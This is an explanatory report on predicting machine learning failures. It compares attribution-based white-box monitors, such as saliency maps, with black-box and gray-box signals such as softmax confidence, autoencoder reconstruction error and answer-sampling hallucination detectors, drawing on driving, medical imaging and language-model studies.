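# Attribution-Based and Black-Box Methods for Predicting Machine Learning Failures

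## What are white-box and black-box failure prediction?

A failure predictor, or monitor, estimates the chance that a machine learning model's output is wrong for each input. It runs alongside a trained model, such as a network that steers a car, a classifier that sorts medical scans, or a chatbot. When the monitor's score passes a threshold, it raises an alarm and the case goes to a safer alternative, such as the driver taking the wheel or a radiologist reading the scan.

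A black-box monitor predicts a model's failures from its inputs and outputs alone. A white-box monitor also uses the model's internals, such as its weights, the activations of its artificial neurons, or its gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes. Some white-box monitors rely on attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. For an image, these scores form a heatmap called a saliency map. If a driving model is about to leave the road because it is responding to a shadow instead of the lane markings, the heatmap may reveal this even when the steering angle does not.

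### What counts as a failure

A monitor that predicts errors needs a definition of an error, which is easy to give for image classifiers. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) uses a failure label that equals 1 when the predicted class differs from the true class and 0 otherwise.

A steering network's predicted angle is almost never exactly right, so labelling a prediction as a failure requires an error threshold. Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), who proposed predicting reliability "through a white-box approach" in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, set the threshold at five degrees. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) define failure as a simulated car leaving the track, and the monitor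 has to raise the alarm one to three seconds beforehand. The same moment can be a failure under one definition but not the other, because a car may stay on the track after a six-degree error on a wide, straight road, or leave it after a series of smaller errors.

For language models, the usual failure is a hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or unsupported. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, counts an answer as a failure when its meaning does not match the reference answer. It uses another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to label the answers and excludes cases where the model declined to answer. A monitor tested this way is partly predicting GPT-4o-mini's labels, including the incorrect ones.

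A failure predictor has to give a score before anyone knows the right answer, whereas an explanation starts from a known error and looks for its cause. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) deals with explanation, proposing how to investigate AI systems after an incident. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) object that most internal monitors show only that some internal state correlates with errors, not why the computation went wrong. That objection is fair if the goal is debugging, but a predictor needs only a correlation that holds up in use. Conversely, a heatmap that helps an engineer understand a known mistake may be useless for flagging mistakes no one has found yet.

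### Failures and unfamiliar inputs

Many monitors detect out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the model's training data, rather than errors. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) treated detecting errors and detecting out-of-distribution inputs as related but separate problems, and proposed the classifier's highest class probability as a simple score for both.

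*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the inputs on which a model is correct from the inputs that resemble its training data. The two sets overlap but are not identical. A model can be right about an unfamiliar input, which makes an out-of-distribution alarm false, or wrong about an ordinary input, which triggers no alarm. The paper's brightness test shows the first kind of mismatch. A classifier of small photographs was right on 93.7% of the originals, 80.4% of the photographs with moderate added brightness and 37.9% of those with severe added brightness. If a monitor flagged every moderately brightened photograph, about four in five of those alarms would be false.

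The second kind matters more for safety. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, using their knowledge of where each test image came from. The detector should do best on tests with classes the model had never seen, but even there it missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most of the 18 experiments. It did worse on corrupted images and on adversarial ones, which an attacker has altered to fool the model. The errors it missed were all ordinary test images that the model got wrong.

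Real detectors are further from the target than this perfect one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that many of them measure whether an input produces unusual features or an unconfident prediction, and neither is the same as coming from a different distribution. Unfamiliarity can still be a useful signal. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) give each input two scores, one for familiarity and one for the likely correctness of the prediction, and accept the output only if both scores pass their thresholds. But an out-of-distribution input is only one possible cause of failure, so a monitor should be judged on how well it predicts failures.

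### Three levels of access

The split between black-box and white-box needs a middle term, because many models report a probability along with each output. Li and colleagues' hallucination benchmark uses three levels:

- **Black-box** monitors use only inputs and final outputs. SelfCheckGPT, for example, samples several answers to one question and checks whether they support or contradict the main answer.
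- **Gray-box** monitors also use the probabilities that the model assigns to its outputs. For a classifier that can be the highest class probability. For a language model it can be perplexity, which is high when the model gave its own words low probability.
- **White-box** monitors use hidden activations, gradients, weights or anything computed from them. The simplest is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to tell right outputs from wrong ones.

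Versions of the same method can require different levels of access to the model. Semantic entropy, for example, groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out the answers are across the groups. The standard version weights the groups by the model's probabilities, so it is gray-box. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) describes a second version that counts how often each meaning appears and needs only the text of the answers.

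The middle level exists because, according to *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026), commercial interfaces commonly expose token probabilities but not internal states. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes as typical of most current third-party evaluations.

Papers define these categories differently. Zhao and colleagues use "white-box" only for attribution graphs, which are maps of a language model's computation whose edges show how strongly one internal feature influenced another. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) puts both activations and probabilities in a middle category between white-box and black-box. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of hallucination, has no middle category.

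| Source | Text only | Output probabilities | Activations | Gradients or attribution graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (*OpenHalDet*) | black | gray | white | white |
| Zhao and colleagues | black | black | gray | white |
| *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* | black | gray | gray | white |
| *Loki's Dance of Illusions* | black | white | white | white |

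The rest of this report uses the definitions in the first row. Under these definitions, Zhao and colleagues' "black-box" baselines are gray-box, and their "gray-box" probes are white-box. The baselines all use output probabilities, so outperforming them doesn't show whether a method would also outperform those that compare sampled answers as text.

Two further usages don't fit the table. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses "grey-box" to mean having a deployed system's logs, prompts and tool records but not the model's weights. Some monitors never access the model but still need its training data. SelfOracle, a driving monitor, trains an autoencoder (a network that compresses images and rebuilds them) on the driving model's training images and treats a poor reconstruction as a warning. Its inventors called it black-box. Grewal and colleagues keep that label for simplicity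 but note in a footnote that "data-box" would be more accurate.

### Attribution, from the gradient upward

Suppose a classifier gives image $x$ a score $S_c(x)$ for class $c$, say "gazelle". The oldest and simplest saliency map is the derivative of that score with respect to every pixel:

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

To compute it, we run the image forward through the network, take the gazelle score, and work backward through the layers to the pixels. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* describes this method and notes that most later methods are variations on it. A large value at a pixel means that a tiny change there would change the score a lot.

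A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to an input, which is easy to mistake for how much the input contributes to the output. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses a linear model of an investor's capital, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second. If the investor puts 1,000 into the first and 50 into the second, the first contributes 1,050 to the final capital and the second only 500, even though the second has a gradient almost ten times larger.

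Raw gradient maps also look noisy. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that the derivative can change sharply between two images that look identical to a person. Their remedy is to make about 50 copies of the image, add random noise of 10–20% of the pixel range to each, compute a gradient map for every copy, and average the maps. The averaged map looks cleaner, but it is harder to say whether it is more accurate. They acknowledge that the scattered pixels in the raw map might reflect what the network really does.

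Averaging does not fix a second defect, saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates it with a function that rises in a straight line from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays flat afterward. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, so the gradient method assigns the input an attribution of 0, even though the output is 1 instead of 0 only because of the input. Averaging the gradient over small amounts of noise around $x=2$ still gives 0, because the function is flat there too.

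Their answer, Integrated Gradients, compares the input with a baseline $x'$, often a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line between the two. For feature $i$ of a model $F$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the toy case, the baseline is 0 and the distance is 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the output. Attributions always sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. The drawback is that they depend on the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, a black pixel gets an attribution of zero even when it is part of the object in the picture, such as a black ball.

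SHAP also satisfies completeness, using the Shapley value from game theory. It puts the features in some order, switches them one at a time from baseline to actual value, and credits each with the change it causes. It then averages these credits over all possible orders. A 100-by-100 image has 10,000 features and far too many orders to try, so practical versions approximate the average. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can disagree even when both are computed exactly. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley method splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between the two answers "somewhat subjective".

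Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey these methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that none is free of assumptions. SHAP, for instance, needs a definition of an absent feature, and different definitions give different values whenever features are correlated. They also warn against reading an attribution as the causal effect of changing the feature in the world.

### Two distinctions that people often merge

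"Attribution-based" describes what a method produces, while "white-box" describes what access it needs.

| | Needs only queries (black-box or gray-box) | Uses internals (white-box) |
|---|---|---|
| **Produces attributions** | SHAP, LIME, covering up parts of the image | Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, attribution graphs |
| **Produces no attributions** | SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy, highest class probability | Probes on activations, FailSAE |

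LIME, in the top left cell, queries the model on many altered copies of an input and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. The coefficients are the attributions. Neither LIME nor SHAP reads the network's internals, but both usually use the model's scores and so count as gray-box. In the opposite corner, a probe reads activations and returns one number, the chance of an error, without identifying which pixels or words mattered. *FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) describes a more elaborate monitor of this kind. It rewrites an image model's activations as 49,152 candidate concepts, keeps the 300 strongest, and feeds them to a small network that predicts whether the output is correct. A person can inspect the active concepts, but their activations show only what is present in the model's representation, not how much it contributed to the answer.

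When a saliency-based monitor outperforms one that uses only camera images, the gain might come from attribution specifically or from any use of the model's internals. Only a comparison with another method that uses the internals, such as a probe, can show which explanation is right.

The top right cell needs a caveat because some attribution methods, including the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, depend only on the function from inputs to outputs. Two networks that compute the same function therefore get the same attributions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad and SHAP as sharing this property, while DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation depend on how the network is built. In principle, anyone who can query precise scores can approximate a gradient by changing one pixel at a time slightly. For the 102-by-364-pixel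 images in Mohseni and colleagues' study, that would take over 37,000 queries per image. Internal access reduces the work to a single backward pass, but the resulting gradient contains no information that queries couldn't provide.

### Measuring a monitor

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. A monitor flags 135 of them: 40 wrong ones and 95 correct ones.

Recall is the share of failures the monitor flags (40 of 50, or 80%). The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs it flags (95 of 950, or 10%). Precision is the share of its alarms that correspond to actual failures (40 of 135, or about 30%). Accuracy would be misleading here because this monitor is right about 895 of the 1,000 outputs, while one that never raised an alarm would be right about 950.

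Driving studies often combine precision $P$ and recall $R$ into a single score, F3:

$$F_3 = \frac{10PR}{9P + R}$$

The example gives about 0.68. Grewal and colleagues choose this formula because a missed failure is far worse on the road than a needless warning. However, the formula also gives a high score to a monitor that always sounds the alarm, which scores 0.91 if half of the test cases are failures.

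All of these numbers depend on the threshold. Grewal and colleagues set theirs without using any failures, by fitting a statistical distribution to the monitor's scores during normal driving and placing the threshold so that only a chosen small share of normal moments would exceed it. AUROC doesn't require a threshold. Pairing each of the 50 wrong outputs with each of the 950 correct ones gives 47,500 pairs, and AUROC is the share of pairs in which the wrong output has the higher score. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

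A monitor can have a respectable AUROC and still be unusable, because AUROC doesn't account for how rare failures are. If only 2 in 1,000 outputs were wrong, the monitor in the example would have a precision of under 2% instead of 30%, even with the same recall and false alarm rate. Zhao and colleagues tested their method on a set of logic problems where 0.2% of the reasoning steps were wrong. It reached an AUROC of 0.76, but its precision, averaged over levels of recall, was about 1%. To catch 95% of the errors, it had to flag 79% of the correct steps.

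An operator may most need to know what happens when flagged outputs are withheld. In the first example, 865 outputs remain and 10 of them are wrong, so the error rate falls from 5% to about 1.2%, but 95 correct answers are withheld too. Jaeger and colleagues recommend averaging this remaining error rate over all thresholds, which gives a measure called AURC (lower is better). Their reason is that some monitoring methods require retraining the model, and a retrained model may make more mistakes that are also easier to spot. That would raise AUROC even though the system as a whole got worse, whereas AURC counts the extra mistakes.

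## How well can failures be predicted without looking inside the model?

A monitor with no access to a model's internals can check whether an input resembles the training data, how much probability the model gave its answer, and whether the model gives the same answer when run again. Each of these signals predicts failures better than chance but misses some kind of failure. For image classifiers, the highest class probability takes the least compute and is the hardest signal to beat, even for methods that use the model's internals.

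### Unfamiliar inputs

A steering network outputs an angle with no probability attached, so a driving monitor has little to work with on the output side. SelfOracle uses the camera images instead. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019) train its autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds images, on normal driving only. It becomes good at rebuilding sunny roads and stays bad at rebuilding rain, snow and darkness, because its training images contain none. The score is the reconstruction error, which is the squared difference between the image $x$ and its rebuilt version $x'$, averaged over width $W$, height $H$ and $C$ colour channels:

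$$d(x,x') = \frac{1}{WHC}\sum_{i,j,c}\big(x_{ijc} - x'_{ijc}\big)^2$$

Turning this score into an alarm takes a threshold. If the error at each pixel roughly follows a bell curve, the sum of the squared errors roughly follows a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve over positive numbers with a shape $\alpha$ and a rate $\beta$. Stocco and colleagues fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the errors from normal driving and choose an acceptable false alarm rate $\varepsilon$. With $F$ as the cumulative form of the fitted curve, the threshold is the point that only a share $\varepsilon$ of normal errors should exceed:

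$$\theta = F^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)$$

For one of SelfOracle's autoencoders, the fit gives $\alpha = 15$ and $\beta = 392$. The average error is 15/392, or about 0.038, and the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate is about 0.065. During a drive, SelfOracle averages the error over the last few frames before comparing it with the threshold, so that one odd image does not set off the alarm.

The original test ran in a driving simulator. Three steering networks each drove two laps of three tracks under eight conditions, for a total of 72 simulations. One condition matched the training weather. The others added a day-night cycle, rain, snow, fog, or the day-night cycle with one of those kinds of weather. The analysis divided the recordings into 30-frame windows of about three seconds. An alarm counted as a success only if its window ended at least four seconds before the car left the road or hit something.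 The version with the highest recall used a variational autoencoder, which learns a probability distribution over the compressed images. It anticipated 405 of 526 such episodes, or 77%.

The paper's introduction pairs that 77% with a false alarm rate of 1% in normal driving, but the results do not contain this combination:

| Chosen false alarm rate | Episodes anticipated | False alarms, normal driving | False alarms, altered conditions | Precision, altered conditions |
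|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 28% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 32% |

The fitted distribution kept false alarm rates in normal driving at or below the chosen levels. The 4.6% rate that accompanies 77% recall is still high, because with three-second windows it means roughly one false alarm per minute of ordinary driving, compared with about one every 25 minutes at the stricter setting. In bad weather, about seven alarms in ten were false at either setting. Stocco and colleagues also tested their own version of DeepRoad, an earlier method that compares image features with those of the training set. It predicted only 33% of the episodes at a similar false alarm rate.

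SelfOracle's reported ability to predict failures up to six seconds ahead may depend on how it was tested. Its performance fell only slightly when the test required warnings 60 frames before the failure, which surprised Stocco and colleagues. They suspect this was because the simulator made the weather worse gradually, so the images already looked abnormal long before the car got into trouble. A sudden hazard, such as a child running into the road, would not give such early warning.

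The test also favours SelfOracle because the failures were of the kind that an unfamiliarity score should catch. All three steering networks could complete several laps in normal conditions without an incident, so the failures came from conditions that the networks had not trained on. The score does not depend on the steering network, so the same camera image gets the same score whether the network in control is good or bad. Grewal and colleagues point out that the only link between SelfOracle and the steering network is their shared training set.

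Suppose a steering network was trained on too few left-hand bends and turns too late at one on a sunny day. SelfOracle's autoencoder has reconstructed hundreds of sunny roads, so it reconstructs this one almost perfectly. The reconstruction error stays low, and the car leaves the road without an alarm. Grewal and colleagues list inadequate training data and poor training settings among the common defects of this type. A later monitor that uses the steering network's saliency maps caught more failures than SelfOracle did.

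Image classifiers have the same problem. For the ten-class classifier in *ShiftGuard* (2026), the two most common mistakes were labelling a dog as a cat (67 images) and a cat as a dog (66 images). Both classes were in its training data, so a check for unfamiliar inputs would not be expected to flag these images.

### Output probabilities

A classifier's last layer gives every class $c$ a raw score $z_c$, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

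$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Three common failure scores come from these numbers. The maximum softmax probability is the largest $p_c$, and a low value is a warning. Entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over the classes, and energy measures how small the logits are overall. For both of these, a high value is the warning:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c \qquad\qquad E = -\log \sum_c e^{z_c}$$

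If a model gives an image logits of 4, 2 and 1 for three classes, the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, the entropy is 0.52 and the energy is −4.17. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities and entropy unchanged but lowers the energy to −14.17. Energy therefore contains information that softmax removes, so it cannot be computed from the output of a service that returns only probabilities.

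That extra information has not helped to find errors. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) compared the scores on four convolutional networks and four image datasets. The average AUROC was 0.876 for maximum softmax, 0.870 for entropy and 0.784 for energy. They attribute energy's weak result to the overall scale of the logits, which training had left uncalibrated in these networks. Maximum softmax and entropy are close to interchangeable, with a rank correlation that rounds to 1.000 on the test images in *ShiftGuard*.

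Softmax probabilities can predict failures despite their reputation for overconfidence, because overconfidence need not change how they rank outputs. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) show this in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* by simulating two models that make identical predictions. The first model's confidence, $p$, equals its probability of being correct. The second model's confidence is $0.9 + 0.1p$, so a prediction with a 50% chance of being correct gets 95% confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.02 for the first model and 0.45 for the second, but both have an AUROC of 0.82 because their confidences rank the predictions in the same order. A monitor that ranks outputs by confidence therefore only needs a different threshold for the second model.

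Rounding alone can disrupt the ranking of predictions by confidence. Jaeger and colleagues found that a vision transformer (a type of image network) often produced top probabilities so close to 1 that the computer stored them as exactly 1, leaving those images tied for first place. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, softmax had an AUROC of 0.95 with 64-bit numbers, 0.86 with the usual 32-bit numbers and 0.69 with 16-bit numbers. Monitoring a model through an interface that rounds its probabilities should lead to a similar loss.

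### The two benchmarks of 2022

By 2022, researchers had proposed many scores that were supposed to improve on softmax, usually with a test on a few datasets that suited the method. Two benchmarks put them through a common test. Both included several white-box scores, which makes them a useful check on what internal access was worth at the time:

| White-box score | How it works | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
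| ConfidNet | A small network reads the classifier's features and estimates the probability of the true class | Both |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Random parts of the classifier switch off over repeated runs, and the score comes from the averaged output | Both |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance between the image's features and those of the training classes | Jaeger and colleagues |
| TrustScore | Distance to the nearest training example of any other class, divided by the distance to the nearest one of the predicted class | Bernhardt and colleagues |
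| DUQ | Distance between the image's features and the centre of each class | Bernhardt and colleagues |
| Laplace, SWAG | Estimates of how much the output would vary across other plausible sets of weights | Bernhardt and colleagues |

Jaeger and colleagues used six image collections, including wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, microscope slides of tissue, and house numbers. They tested the scores on ordinary test images, on images with 15 types of corruption at five strengths, on unfamiliar varieties of known classes, and on entirely new classes. They rated the scores by AURC, the average remaining error rate.

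No published method beat softmax across this range, and the alternatives performed unevenly. ConfidNet, for example, would have ranked first on the tissue slides alone, where it halved the remaining error rate from 1.0% to 0.5%, but it more than doubled the rate on the wildlife photographs, from 6.2% to 14.3%.

The result only partly favors monitors without internal access, though. Jaeger and colleagues count two versions of softmax as baselines, plain softmax and softmax averaged by Monte Carlo dropout, and as a pair they are best or close to best almost everywhere. The second version is white-box because dropout requires control over how the network runs. With a convolutional network on the wildlife photographs, dropout lowered the remaining error rate from 6.2% to 5.3%. With a vision transformer on tissue slides from hospitals absent from the training data, it raised the rate from 6.3%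 to 30.4%. Plain softmax was not the best choice everywhere, but it had no comparable failure.

New classes were the exception to the general finding, because softmax probabilities add up to 1 over the classes the network was trained on. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates apes from bears and is shown a picture of a meerkat. It has to divide all of the probability between "ape" and "bear", and it can give most of it to either one. Scores designed to detect out-of-distribution inputs did better than softmax on images far from the training task, but worse on subtler changes, which are probably more common in practice.

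Bernhardt and colleagues tested nine scores on six medical imaging datasets: colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal CT scans, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and photographs of the retina. They left out unfamiliar inputs because, they argued, most of the images a hospital system receives will be of the expected kind. Where possible, they ran every score on the same trained classifier, and they repeated the training five times. They compared the scores using AUROC and the share of errors missed at a false alarm rate of 20%. They rejected AURC, the measure Jaeger and colleagues prefer, because a method that makes the classifier more accurate gets a better AURC even if it is no better at spotting errors.

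Two teams with opposite views on how to evaluate a monitor both found that no score consistently beat softmax. This was also true on the medical images, and repeating the experiment with two other network designs did not change the result. Ensembles, which average several separately trained copies of the classifier, raised accuracy on the kidney cells from 66.3% to 68.2% but did not make errors reliably easier to detect. TrustScore did well on some datasets but badly on the kidney cells and chest X-rays. The network's features separated the classes poorly on those two datasets, so the nearest training examples were little help in identifying the correct class.

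Softmax was a strong baseline, with an AUROC above 0.75 on every medical dataset, but it was not a good monitor on most of them because it still missed a large share of the errors at a false alarm rate of 20%. Bernhardt and colleagues describe the problem as far from solved.

### Has anything beaten softmax since?

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) mostly confirms the earlier result. It tested 19 existing scores on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, along with corrupted, artistic and deliberately difficult versions of the images. Plain softmax had an average AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85, depending on the network, compared with 0.67 to 0.77 for energy. Scores based only on the network's features also did worse than softmax. The only existing score that was competitive with softmax combines it with a measurement of the features.

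Their own method also combines the two, and it matched or beat softmax in 379 of 385 test conditions. The average gain was below 0.01 AUROC on each of the three networks they report in detail, and there was almost no gain where softmax already ranked errors well.

They attribute the gain to other information that maximum softmax discards. One of their networks represents each image by 768 numbers before the final layer, and maximum softmax reduces these to a single value. From any given image, a small step in one direction of the 768-dimensional space changes that value fastest, while small steps in the 767 directions at right angles to it leave the value practically unchanged. Two photographs can therefore get the same confidence for "gazelle" even though one has typical gazelle features and the other has very odd ones. Most of this variation turned out to be useless for finding errors,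 which explains why so many feature-based scores fail.

Adding features can also make error prediction worse. In *ShiftGuard*, a combination of confidence, entropy and distance in feature space detected errors less well than confidence alone. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) used chest X-rays from three sites and found that the model's confidence margin was the best single signal in five of six comparisons. Where it was best, its AUROC for positive findings was only 0.65 to 0.69, which is a poor basis for deciding which X-rays a radiologist can skip.

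Averaging gives the clearest improvement that doesn't require access to the model's internals. Kalita and Singh mirrored and slightly shifted each image, then averaged the classifier's confidence across all the copies. This raised the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939 for networks trained directly on CIFAR-10, but made no difference in a separate group of 13 models.

### Disagreement between repeated answers

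A language model assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word it writes, not to the claim as a whole. A low probability may only mean that the same fact can be phrased in several natural ways. Sampling methods get around this by asking the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and comparing the answers.

SelfCheckGPT compares each sentence of the main response with each of the other samples and averages the results, so a sentence with little support in the other samples gets a high hallucination score. *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* states the underlying assumption that a model tends to reproduce facts consistently, while details it makes up vary from sample to sample. If a generated biography gives a birth year of 1941 and the other samples give 1938, 1945 and 1952, the year is probably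 made up.

Semantic entropy suits short answers. A second language model compares the sampled answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" then count as one answer. With $q_k$ as the share of the samples, or of their total probability, in group $k$, the score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k$$

If seven of ten sampled answers are Canberra, two are Sydney and one is Melbourne, the score is 0.80. If all ten are the same, it is 0.

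SelfCheckGPT's results in the *Low-Cost* paper are modest. It was tested on 238 generated biographies in which people had checked all 1,908 sentences. About 73% of the sentences contained an error, so guessing gives a precision of 73%. SelfCheckGPT's precision, averaged over levels of recall, was 82%. On the harder task of finding seriously wrong sentences in biographies that were not wholly invented, it scored 46%, compared with 30% for guessing.

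Sampling takes a lot of computation because each check requires several full responses. The *Low-Cost* method requires only one. It uses a separate, freely available model to convert the text into a sequence of vectors, then fits two simple equations that predict each vector from the one before, one equation on true texts and the other on false texts. The method flags a new text if the "false" equation predicts its vectors better. On the biographies it averaged 83% on the first task, slightly above SelfCheckGPT. That comparison is weak evidence because the method was trained on 206 labelled biographies and tested on only 32, and it was compared with only one of several versions of SelfCheckGPT. Its results also vary a great deal between datasets. The best version reached 99% balanced accuracy on one set of summaries but 68% on a set of questions from several fields, where guessing would give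 50%. The 99% result may partly reflect the style of the false summaries in that set.

All sampling methods miss errors that the model repeats consistently. Suppose a model has learned the common misconception that Sydney is the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten. The semantic entropy is 0, as it would be for ten correct answers, and SelfCheckGPT finds support for the claim in every sample. More samples do not help, because these methods measure how consistent the model's answers are.

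Kalita and Singh measured the same effect in image classifiers. They made six mild changes to each image, such as blurring or brightening it, and recorded how often the predicted label stayed the same. This is a black-box test, since it needs only the predicted labels. On retinal scans, four networks were right about 62% to 65% of the time but kept their label 91% to 93% of the time. (One of the six changes had no effect on these scans, which slightly inflates the second figure.) Many of the predictions were therefore stable but wrong. This was partly because the training and test scans had different mixes of diagnoses.

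Across all their datasets, label stability had an AUROC of 0.70, against 0.88 for softmax from a single run. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence it was no better than guessing. A short inequality explains most of this. Let $\gamma$ be the gap between the two highest logits and $\Delta$ the change in the logits after a disturbance. The label can flip only if

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert$$

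Stability thus depends on the gap, which the confidence score already reflects, and on how far the logits move. When Kalita and Singh compared images with similar gaps, how far the logits moved barely helped distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones (AUROC 0.515). For a classifier that exposes its probabilities, checking stability mostly measures confidence again, with 8 to 15 times the computation. This applies only partly to language models, whose word probabilities are a poorer guide to whether a claim is true.

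Checking whether a prediction stays stable under mild changes to the input is worth the extra computation when something has corrupted the model's confidence. Kalita and Singh altered images with a standard attack that makes tiny changes to the pixels to force a mistake. Softmax confidence separated the attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.37, worse than guessing, because the model tended to be more confident in its wrong answers on attacked images than in its right answers on clean ones. The consistency score, which combines label stability with the change in confidence, reached 0.83. An attacker who knows about the check can evade it by looking for errors that survive the mild changes, but far fewer of those attacks succeed.

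## Do saliency maps predict driving failures better than camera images?

A saliency map depends on the steering network as well as the camera image, so it might expose faults in the network that SelfOracle, which uses only the image, would miss. In the first two tests of this idea, monitors that used saliency maps caught more failures than monitors that used camera images. A re-test in 2024 found the advantage only on deliberately damaged networks. Overall, both kinds of monitor did worse than comparing the steering angles of several networks.

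### Training one network to predict another's errors

Mohseni and colleagues trained a second network, the student, to predict the errors of PilotNet, a small Nvidia network that turns one image from a front camera into a steering angle. The student has the same design but takes PilotNet's saliency map as its input. Its target is PilotNet's angle minus the angle in the driving record, so if PilotNet chooses 3° where the record shows 9°, the target is −6°.

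The saliency maps come from VisualBackProp, which averages the responses of all the filters in each of PilotNet's five convolutional layers to produce one map per layer. Starting from the last convolutional layer, it enlarges the map, multiplies it pixel by pixel with the map of the layer before, and repeats this until it reaches the image. A pixel in the saliency map is bright only if filters responded there at every level. The method ignores the final layers, which turn the responses into a steering angle. The saliency map therefore shows where PilotNet found visual structure, such as lane markings, but not how that structure affected the steering.

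An accurate steering network makes too few errors to train a student model to predict them. Mohseni and colleagues therefore used a weakly trained PilotNet to produce the saliency maps and errors, though a well-trained network might make different mistakes. The student also did not learn until they copied PilotNet's convolutional layers into it, perhaps because the maps contain less information than the original images.

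For comparison, they trained a student on the camera images themselves. The table shows the share of steering errors above five degrees that each student caught:

| Steering angle | Recall with saliency maps | Recall with camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30–60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60–90° | 68% | 68% |

Almost all of the advantage of saliency maps over camera images is in gentle steering. They have no advantage in the sharpest turns, probably because the camera image already shows that an error is likely. PilotNet has no navigation data, so it cannot determine which way the driver means to turn at an intersection. A student that has learned to recognise intersections can therefore predict a large error without any information about PilotNet's internals.

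These recall figures are hard to interpret because they come without a false alarm rate. A student that predicted a six-degree error for every image would have a recall of 100% in all three rows. Recall could have risen from 18% to 42% because saliency maps help the student distinguish good steering from bad, or only because the student trained on them raises more alarms. The student's predictions were also closer to PilotNet's actual errors on average when it used saliency maps, which is some evidence for the first explanation, since a student that overestimated every error would tend to do badly on that measure. But that average covers all images, so it is weak evidence of accuracy near the five-degree threshold for an alarm. Mohseni and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

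They also suggest that saliency maps outperform an earlier monitor by Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*. The evidence does not support that comparison. Hecker and colleagues used about 150,000 video sequences from Swiss roads, while Mohseni and colleagues had 54,000 single images. The definitions of failure also differ, although both use five degrees. Hecker and colleagues count a failure if the steering is off by at least five degrees or the speed by at least 2 km/h at any point in the next two seconds. (They also test two looser pairs of limits.)

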